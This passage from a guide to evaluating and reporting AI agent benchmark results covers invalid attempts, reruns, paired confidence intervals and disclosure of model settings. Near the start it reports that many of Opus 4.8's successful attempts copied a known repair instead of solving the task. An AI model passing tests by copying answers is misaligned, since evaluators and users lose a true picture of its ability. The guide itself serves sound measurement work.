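Cursor also had an AI agent read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts without knowing which had passed. The agent concluded that 63% of the successful attempts had copied a known repair instead of working one out. Those attempts account for about 55 points of the 87.1% score, yet the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer look up the answer, so Opus 4.8 can apparently solve most of those tasks without help. This makes the copying rate a poor measure of how much the score was inflated. The strict score is a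 better measure, though it may slightly exaggerate the inflation because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as software manuals.

Cursor promotes its private benchmark as an alternative, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so the result is unlikely to be self-serving.

### Deciding whose failure it was

Test designers broadly agree that, in clear cases, a model's score should reflect its own failures but not those of the test system. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of analysing brain recordings, reruns an attempt after a lost connection, a rate limit or a container that failed to start, but counts the attempt if the model writes code that crashes. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* applies the same principle to marking. It counts an unreadable answer from the model as wrong, but gives the attempt no score if the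 grader's verdict is unreadable.

The model is usually responsible for a timeout. *TerminalWorld* (2026), another command-line test, and *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents find stored instructions, both fail an agent that runs out of time. Buchanan and colleagues instead grade whatever the agent left behind when time ran out, and 11.8% of these attempts pass. Both rules are defensible, but they give different scores. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) excludes attempts that time out because of the provider, treating a stall of more than 90 seconds as an outage.

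Some attempts go wrong in two ways, such as a tool failure followed by a bad decision. For these, *Context2Agent Bench* checks the causes in a fixed order, starting with the harness. Without such an order, an evaluator could choose whichever explanation favored the model.

Failures are harder to classify when an agent makes its container run out of memory. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must fit a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, and if the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others write the calculation themselves and stay within the limit. Anthropic counts the out-of-memory crash as a system error, even though the agent caused it by choosing to install the packages.

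A workable rule is to count an out-of-memory crash as a model failure if the memory limit was part of the test for every model, a known correct solution runs within it with room to spare, and the agent's own commands used the memory. Buchanan and colleagues suggest a limit of at least 1.5 times what the correct solution and the checks need. The attempt is invalid if another job on the same computer used the memory or the limit was too low for the correct solution.

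Rerunning crashes that the agent caused would inflate its score. Suppose an agent chooses a method that always runs out of memory and crashes half the time, and a method that works 80% of the time otherwise. Its true success rate is 40%, but it would score 60% with one rerun after each crash and 80% with unlimited reruns. Inspect's *Handling Errors* gives a similar warning and advises comparing the results of retried tasks with the rest.

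In *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage servers and networks, the harness retries only if something fails before the agent starts work. Once the agent has started, the attempt counts. If the agent damages the system so badly that the checks can't run, it gets zero, so it can't get a retry by breaking its own environment.

How to count a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. A refusal is a failure for a user who needed an answer, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test with unexpectedly low scores. In the transcripts, the model sometimes declined steps it called "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.

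### Counting invalid attempts

Suppose the invented model A attempts 100 tasks once each, with 68 passes, 24 failures and 8 invalid attempts.

| Treatment of the 8 invalid attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 68 / 100 = 68% |
| Leave them out | 68 / 92 = 73.9% |
| Assume they would all have passed | 76 / 100 = 76% |
| Rerun them, with 4 passes | 72 / 100 = 72% |

The complete result must lie between 68% and 76%. This 8-point range equals the share of attempts that were invalid. If an evaluator counted invalid attempts as failures for one model and excluded them for another, two identical models would appear to be 5.9 points apart.

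Leaving out the invalid attempts assumes that the model would have passed those eight tasks at the same rate as the other 92, which means about six of them. It passed four in the reruns, which could be chance but could also mean that the tasks were harder than average. Tasks that crash are often harder, since long and demanding tasks have more opportunity to crash. Rerunning avoids the assumption, so it is the best treatment when the cause has been fixed.

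If a rerun is impossible, the evaluator should publish the number of invalid attempts and the scores with and without them, as *TerminalWorld* routinely does. The number matters most when many attempts are missing. *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026), by Fronset, a company that sells access to a range of models, reports an extreme case. GPT-6 Sol scored 8.98 out of 10 at writing titles for publications, but only 10% of its attempts had produced an answer.

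Software can hide missing scores when it averages over runs. If a task has one pass and one attempt without a score, Inspect's default average for that task is 100%, and its summary doesn't count the missing score. The evaluator therefore has to count invalid attempts in the individual runs.

Some studies keep every error in the total. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) did so on an older version of Terminal-Bench, where the checks for five tasks timed out with both harnesses it compared, even when allowed an hour. Counting these tasks lowered both scores equally.

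### Rules to fix before the test

The evaluator should write down the rules before seeing any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends going further and having the whole plan reviewed and approved before work on the model begins. For the 100-task test, the rules could be:

1. **An attempt is invalid only if its cause is on a written list.** The list could include provider errors, rate limits, containers that fail to start, the wrong model name and unreadable grader verdicts. Everything else counts.
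2. **The harness makes the reruns.** It repeats an invalid attempt up to twice, in a fresh session with the same settings. If both reruns are invalid, someone who hasn't seen the scores investigates.
3. **The same list and number of reruns apply to every model.** If a shared tool was broken, the harness reruns the affected tasks for all the models.
4. **Nobody chooses reruns by result.** An attempt on the wrong tier is invalid whether it passed or failed.
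5. **The test stops if too many attempts are invalid.** The limit should be well below the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. Inspect can tolerate a chosen share of errors, such as 10%, but in a comparison of two close models that would leave far too wide a range.
6. **The harness keeps the original attempt and its error after a rerun.**

The fourth rule matters because repeating only failures can raise a model's score but never lower it. Model A's two pilot runs disagreed on 10 tasks. If it passed 72 tasks in the first run, 5 of its 28 failures became passes in the second. Repeating only the failures and keeping the better result would give 77%. Repeating every task would also have turned 5 of the 72 passes into failures, leaving the score at 72%.

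If the evaluator finds a new kind of fault during the test, the list may have to change. The evaluator should then apply the change to all attempts already made by every model and mention it in the report.

### Checks before the test

A few hours of checking can prevent most of these failures.

- Run a known correct solution to each task through the harness. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. Buchanan and colleagues found that this check caught tasks that had broken since release more dependably than a review by language models did.
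- Submit an empty answer and a plausible wrong one. Both should fail.
- Run about five tasks on each model from start to finish, including the longest. Compare the returned model name, token counts and extracted answers with what the plan expects.
- Calculate how many messages the full test needs and compare that with the plan's usage limits. Then run at full speed for a few minutes to see whether a rate limit appears.
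- Cause a failure on purpose, for example by killing a container or cutting the connection. The harness should record an error. If it records a wrong answer, it has the same fault as *MANGO Arena*.
- Compare an early score with a published one for the same model, and look for the cause of any large difference.

Language models can help find broken tasks, but people have to confirm the results. When Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to review Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agents flagged 20 of the 28 tasks the team eventually repaired, and about 15 others that the team did not change.

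### Logs to keep and transcripts to read

In addition to the settings record for the whole test, each attempt should have its own log. The log should include the times, model names, token counts, the reason the model stopped, any retries with their errors, the peak memory use and the container's exit code. It should also contain the full reply, the answer the harness extracted from it, and the grader's input and decision. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, stress the grader's records because a grader can mark a clear success as a failure. They cite a scoring fault that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was on one of METR's tests.

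Logs from trial runs need a label so that nobody mixes them with the final results. Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs when preparing logs for analysis, but someone looking for automation failures should examine those runs first.

On a 100-task test, an evaluator can read every failed attempt. On a larger test, the evaluator can read a random sample of failures instead. If harness faults cause 5% of the failures, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one, and if they cause 10%, the chance is 96%.

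Some attempts need closer review than random sampling provides. Dubois and colleagues suggest reviewing attempts that ended near a limit, had tool errors or succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and cases where the model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In their hacking test, a search for words such as "sorry" or "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. A language model can scan for refusals more flexibly, but the evaluator should check a sample of its judgements by hand.

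Evaluators should read passes as well as failures, because a copied solution looks like a success in the results. They should read the same number of each for every model. If they check only a favourite model's failures, they will correct the grader's mistakes against that model but leave the same mistakes in other models' scores.

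## Reporting a score and a lead over another model

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and A scores 72% and B 66%. A's lead is 6 percentage points. It is hard to tell from the two scores alone whether A would stay ahead on other tasks of the same kind, and the two models' results on each task give more information about this.

### Comparing the models task by task

| | B passes | B fails |
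|---|---|---|
| A passes | 58 tasks | 14 tasks |
| A fails | 8 tasks | 20 tasks |

The models got the same result on 78 tasks, so the whole lead comes from the other 22. A alone passed 14 of them and B alone passed 8.

For the paired comparison, each task counts as 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they get the same result. The average difference is 0.06. The average squared difference is 0.22, so the variance is 0.22 − 0.06², or 0.2164, and the standard error of the lead is

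√(0.2164 / 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points

The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 15 points. Because it includes both zero and a lead as large as 15 points, the test doesn't establish either that A is better or that the models are about equal.

Miller recommended this textbook method for language models in 2024. The simpler, unpaired method uses only each model's own standard error, 4.5 points for A and 4.7 for B. It gives the lead a standard error of √(4.5² + 4.7²), or 6.5 points, and an interval from −7 to 19. Pairing subtracts the part of the variation that the models share:

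paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' marks, 0.49 in the example. If the test happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the lead changes less. An unpaired comparison would need nearly 200 tasks to be as precise as the paired one is with 100. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks.

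An exact test avoids the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues warn against using on small benchmarks. If A and B were equally good, each of the 22 tasks on which they differ would be as likely to favour one as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, would then be 0.29. This is the *p*-value, not the probability that the models are equally good.

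The *p*-value depends on the number of disagreements as well as the lead. If A alone had passed 6 tasks and B alone none, the lead would still be 6 points, but *p* would be 0.03. Readers can check *p* if the evaluator publishes all four numbers in the table.

Miller's example compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. Counting wins would wrongly favour Dreadnought, because the intervals for both of its leads include zero. Galleon's lead was measured on 5,000 questions and has an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

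If the tasks come in related groups, the evaluator should subtract the average lead from each task's difference, add up the results within each group, square each group's total, and add the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error of a single model's score, from 0.44 points to 1.34.

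### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Many readers check whether two models' error bars overlap, but this can miss a statistically significant lead. A's 95% interval runs from about 63% to 81% and B's from 57% to 75%. These overlap, and the paired comparison also shows that the lead could be chance. If the 22 disagreements had split 17 to 5, A would have scored 75%, with an interval from about 67% to 83%, and B 63%, with an interval from 54% to 72%. The intervals would still overlap, yet the exact test would give a *p*-value of 0.017.

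The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error. In the example, the models would have to be about 18 points apart before their intervals separated, twice the 9 points needed with the paired interval. Even without pairing, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.006, as Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

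Error bars that show one standard error on each side cause the opposite mistake, because readers can take a gap between two bars as a real difference when it could easily be chance. Each bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, and two bars that just touch correspond to a *p*-value of 0.16 in an unpaired comparison. Arawjo finds that AI developers mostly plot one-standard-error bars or bars with no clear label. Epoch AI, which runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, also plots one standard error. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals instead, which is good advice for single scores, but then judges GPT-5.5's lead by whether these wider bars overlap, despite warning about that shortcut in a footnote. An evaluator who claims a lead should publish the interval for the lead itself.

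### Adding day-to-day variation

The interval from −3 to 15 accounts for the choice of tasks and for chance variation in the models' answers, but not for changes from day to day. If the lead also shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, its standard error becomes √(4.7² + 2²), or 5.1 points, and the interval widens to about −4 to 16. The lead would shift by that much if each model's score had a day-to-day standard deviation of 2 points and the two models' shifts had a correlation of 0.5.

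Day-to-day variation has little effect on the interval here because 100 tasks leave so much other uncertainty. With 1,000 tasks and the same lead, the interval would be 3 to 9 points without that variation and 1 to 11 points with it.

One day's data can't show whether 2 points is the right figure, because a one-day test produces only one daily lead, and a single value has no spread. Dividing the day into hours would show only changes within that day. The evaluator should therefore call the 2 points an assumption or state that the interval covers only one day.

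### What testers and developers disclose

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of tasks and repeats in each test, the weights, the harnesses, the prompts, and the grader models with their effort levels. The company runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value, and sets the maximum output length to the longest the developer allows. The harness retries a failed request up to 30 times, and someone reviews any question that still fails. The company withholds results affected by persistent failures.

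Each model attempts the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience once, the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, and 40 hard physics problems five times. Repeating the smaller tests more often is sensible because luck affects their scores more.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the model with its effort level and fallback setting, "Max, Default Fallback". The summary ranks it first of 74 models with a score of 65 and gives no interval. A rough estimate from the published task counts puts the standard error of the index at most at about 1.5 points, if the tests are independent and their tasks are samples from wider populations. This estimate leaves out one test whose ratings don't fit the formula. A 1-point lead could therefore easily depend on which tasks the tests happen to contain.

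Some leaderboards publish intervals. AA-3D rates models on 55 tasks of building interactive 3D scenes, using Elo scores based on head-to-head comparisons. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports an interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came second. The intervals don't overlap, so the lead is clear. But the leaderboard doesn't show when Fable was tested, so a reader can't tell whether the two models were tested in the same week.

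Developers' release tables put much of this information in footnotes. According to Digital Applied (2026), the standard setup in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 was maximum effort, default sampling and an average of five trials, with competitors' scores copied from their own developers' documents. This tells readers how Anthropic tested its own models but not how other developers tested theirs. These records can also contain mistakes. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on the Vending-Bench test from max to high.

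*Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that, for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a lead of more than three standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. According to the footnotes, both Fable models scored zero on any task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where a safeguard intervened. On some other tests, an Opus model finished the task after a safeguard intervened.

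These notes make some small leads hard to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. That is a lead of 3.5 points, though Zeeb calls it 8 points. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9%.

The release page for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with Opus 5 on nine benchmarks and states that testing used maximum effort. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) criticises the page for not giving the effort level for the Opus 5 results. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. Maier suggests that either the new model improved remarkably or the old one ran under unfavourable conditions.

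The omission is real, but other evidence makes a handicap less likely. The 29.0% had appeared three weeks earlier in the Fable 5.1 table, and the benchmark's public leaderboard, which used Claude Code and three trials per task, listed Opus 5 at 30.0%. This evidence would not settle the question if the leaderboard also ran Opus 5 at lower effort, but a sentence on the release page stating the effort setting would.

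### Tables that combine different tests

*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the release tables for four models that came out in the same week. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the published scores were 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. These scores come from different tests under conditions that the developers only partly disclosed, so they do not give a reliable ranking.

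Google and Meta identify the sources of their competitors' scores. Google states in its notes that results for other companies' models come from those companies unless otherwise stated. Meta drew on its own tests, official leaderboards and other developers' publications. Marie had to infer OpenAI's source. OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeats four scores from Anthropic's table to the decimal, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

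Marie accepts copying a score if the source is clear and the method is the same, because a published score can then be better than a new run in an unfamiliar harness. Copying becomes a problem when the new model gets the latest harness and the highest effort while its rivals' scores come from older or weaker configurations.

The same model's scores on one benchmark can differ widely between tables:

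| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Anthropic and Meta both report Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.3 points in one company's table and 3.6 in the other's. Comparing Opus 5's score from Anthropic's table with Sol's from Meta's would put Sol ahead by 19.8 points. The tables may differ partly because of marking, since a workflow can be graded pass or fail or given partial credit, but Marie could not determine the cause.

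Even a single company can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. According to Maier, Opus 5 scored 74.0% on OSWorld 2.0 in the September table for Opus 5.5, but 75.4% in the Fable 5.1 table three weeks earlier.

### Wording for four cases

The wording of a result should match what the evaluator tested. The following examples continue with models A and B.

With one run on one day, the report should give the interval, name the day and avoid calling either model better:

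> On 1 December 2026, model A passed 72 of 100 programming tasks and model B passed 66, with one attempt at each task. A led by 6 points (95% interval −3 to 15, for that day only). This result does not show which model is better at such tasks.

Here, "A narrowly beats B" would be wrong because it presents an uncertain lead as small but real, and "A and B perform equally well" would be wrong because the interval allows for a lead of 15 points.

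With several runs on one day, a report can give one interval for the fixed set of tasks and another for the wider population of similar tasks. Suppose each model completes five runs with the same average scores, and B's results vary between runs as much as A's. The standard error of the lead then falls from 4.7 to 3.7 points for the wider population, and is 1.4 points for the fixed set.

> In five runs on 1 December 2026, A averaged 72% and B averaged 66% on the same 100 tasks. A was better on these tasks that day, by 6 points (95% interval 3 to 9). For similar tasks, the interval for A's lead is −1 to 13, so A may not be better on those.

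Wang illustrates the effect of repetition with a paired comparison on SWE-bench Verified between two versions of a model in training. With one attempt per task, one version led the other by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging results from five consecutive stages of training increased the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

If the evaluator tests on several days, the daily leads are direct evidence of how stable the result is. Suppose five runs on separate days give leads of 9, 2, 7, 8 and 4 points. Their average is 6 and their standard deviation is 2.9, so the standard error is 2.9 / √5, or 1.3 points. With only five values, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

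> Models A and B each ran the same 100 tasks once on each of five days between 23 November and 5 December 2026. A led B by 9, 2, 7, 8 and 4 points, an average of 6. The 95% interval for the average lead is 2 to 10 points for these tasks in this period, and about −1 to 13 points for similar tasks.

Listing the five leads takes little space and shows readers that A was ahead every day. The figures don't show that the underlying lead changed from day to day, because run-to-run variation alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

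A lead is hardest to report when it changes sign under another reasonable setting. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of five cooperating language-model agents with a simpler system on 100 questions about Korean policy reports. Each system answered every question three times, and correctness was graded from 0 to 2. The five-agent system led by 0.060 (95% interval −0.080 to 0.200) when the grader could see a record of the agents' work. It trailed by 0.010 when the grader saw only the answers, and by 0.118 when a different language model wrote the answers. Its lead in completeness was much clearer, at 0.226 (0.115 to 0.344) when the grader saw only the answers. *MARO* therefore claims that the five-agent system gives more complete answers, but not more correct ones.

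A change of sign doesn't prove that the setting affects the ranking, since two leads near zero will often fall on opposite sides of it by chance. The evaluator should calculate how much the lead changed on each task and give an interval for the average change. Suppose A scores 67% and B 69% at medium effort, the earlier scores were at high effort, and the two leads are independent with equal standard errors:

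> A led by 6 points at high effort (95% interval for A's lead, −3 to 15) and trailed by 2 at medium effort (−11 to 7). The 8-point change could be due to chance (−5 to 21). These results do not support a general claim that either model is better.

Scores at both reasoning settings belong in the main result, because most readers would miss the less favorable one in an appendix. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), for example, reports that Fable 5.2 leads rankings at high effort but does less well at medium and low, which matters to anyone who can't afford high effort.

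### A complete short report

The following report covers the single run of A and B. All its details are invented.

> **Models A and B on 100 programming tasks, 1 December 2026.** A passed 72 of 100 tasks and B passed 66, with one attempt at each task. Both models passed 58 of the same tasks, only A passed 14, only B passed 8, and neither passed 20. A's lead was 6 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 15, paired by task; exact test, *p* = 0.29). The result does not establish which model is better at such tasks. The interval treats the tasks, each from a different software project, as a sample of similar tasks, and it covers one day only. If the lead also varied between days with a standard deviation of 2 points, an assumption that one day's data cannot test, the interval would be −4 to 16. The evaluator requested dated snapshots, A-2026-10-14 and B-2026-09-30, through each developer's own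 API, and every response returned the requested name. Both models ran at high effort, which the evaluator chose in advance and which was the only level tested. High is B's default, and A's is medium. Temperature was unset. The limits were 64,000 tokens per response and 30 minutes per task. The models could read files, edit files and run commands, but had no internet access. The harness was Inspect, with the same instructions for both models, and it used a fresh session and restored the files for every attempt. It ran between 09:00 and 16:00 UTC, gave each task to both models before moving on, and alternated which went first. A program with hidden checks graded the work. Eight of A's attempts and five of B's were invalid because a container failed to start. The harness reran them under rules that the evaluator wrote before the test, and A passed four and B three. Counting the invalid attempts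 as failures would give 68% and 63%. Three of A's attempts and one of B's reached the time limit and count as failures. The marks for every task, the logs and the test code accompany the results.

If there is room for only one line, such as a table row, it could read: "A 72%, B 66%; 100 tasks, one run, high effort, 1 December 2026; lead 6 points (95% interval −3 to 15, one day)."

### Judging someone else's single-run result

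Published results often lack the marks for each task that a paired comparison needs, but the standard error of a lead can be estimated without them. Wang compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, with one attempt per task, the paired standard error of a lead is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*). For model A this gives 4.5 points, near the true value of 4.7. The table shows the lead needed for statistical significance under this rule when scores are around 70%.

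| Tasks in the test | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|
| 66 | 11 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 500 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |
| 3,000 | 1.6 points |

The rule assumes independent tasks and a typical amount of agreement between the models. Two versions of one model may agree more, in which case a smaller lead can be significant. The rule also allows only for chance, so a lead can pass it and still come from unequal settings. A reader can check for this with a few more questions:

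- **Did one team run both models, with the same tasks, grader and harness?** If one score comes from another table, the lead may reflect differences between the tests.
- **What was the effort level for each model?** "Maximum effort" in a footnote may describe only the new model.
- **How many attempts did each score use?** A best-of-five score against a single attempt is not a fair comparison.
- **Did another model answer any of the tasks, and how did the evaluator count refusals and crashes?** A few percent of such attempts can account for a small lead, which is one reason for Anthropic's warning about leads under 3 points.
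- **How many comparisons did the evaluator make?** If two models are equally good on nine independent benchmarks, there is a 37% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.
- **Who chose the setting, and when?** A setting that the evaluator picked after seeing the scores favours whichever model it suits.

Leading on many benchmarks can be stronger evidence than leading on any one. Opus 5.5 scored higher than Opus 5 on all nine benchmarks in its release table. If the models were equally good and the benchmarks independent, one model or the other would win all nine only 0.4% of the time. But if Opus 5 ran at lower effort, that would have lowered its scores on most of the benchmarks at once, so the nine wins can't rule out effort as the explanation.

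### When the settings were not recorded

An evaluator who didn't record the settings may be able to recover some of them from the logs. API responses usually contain the model name, the time and the token counts. If the effort level is unknown, the evaluator can rerun ten of the tasks at each likely level and compare the reasoning token counts with those in the logs. In the earlier invented record for Opus 5.5, the counts at medium and high effort were so far apart that even a rough match would distinguish them. A match is weaker evidence if the model or product has changed since the test. A provider's changelog may show what the default was on the day of the test.

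Logs can also show when a task fell back to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safeguards in Claude Code passed a task from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the switch appeared as a separate event in the log but not in the answer. Evaluators who had kept their logs could separate the two models' answers afterwards.

If the results for each task are available, the paired comparison still works, but it describes the two products only as they ran that day, at unknown settings. If only the totals are available, the uncertainty is greater. Two models that scored 72% and 66% on 100 tasks could have disagreed on anywhere from 6 to 62 of them, so the standard error of the lead could be anywhere from 2.4 to 7.9 points. Wang's rule gives a reasonable guess within that range.

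Without the missing settings, the evaluator can still use the transcripts to find a faulty grader or to show that a model is capable of some behaviour. The disagreements between A and B can also help estimate how many tasks a new test would need.

The evaluator should label each reconstructed setting with a note such as "inferred from token counts" and mark the rest "unknown". A lead that could plausibly come from an unknown setting needs a new test before anyone uses it to choose a model. If the provider still offers the old snapshots, repeating the test on them would also show whether the original scores were typical.
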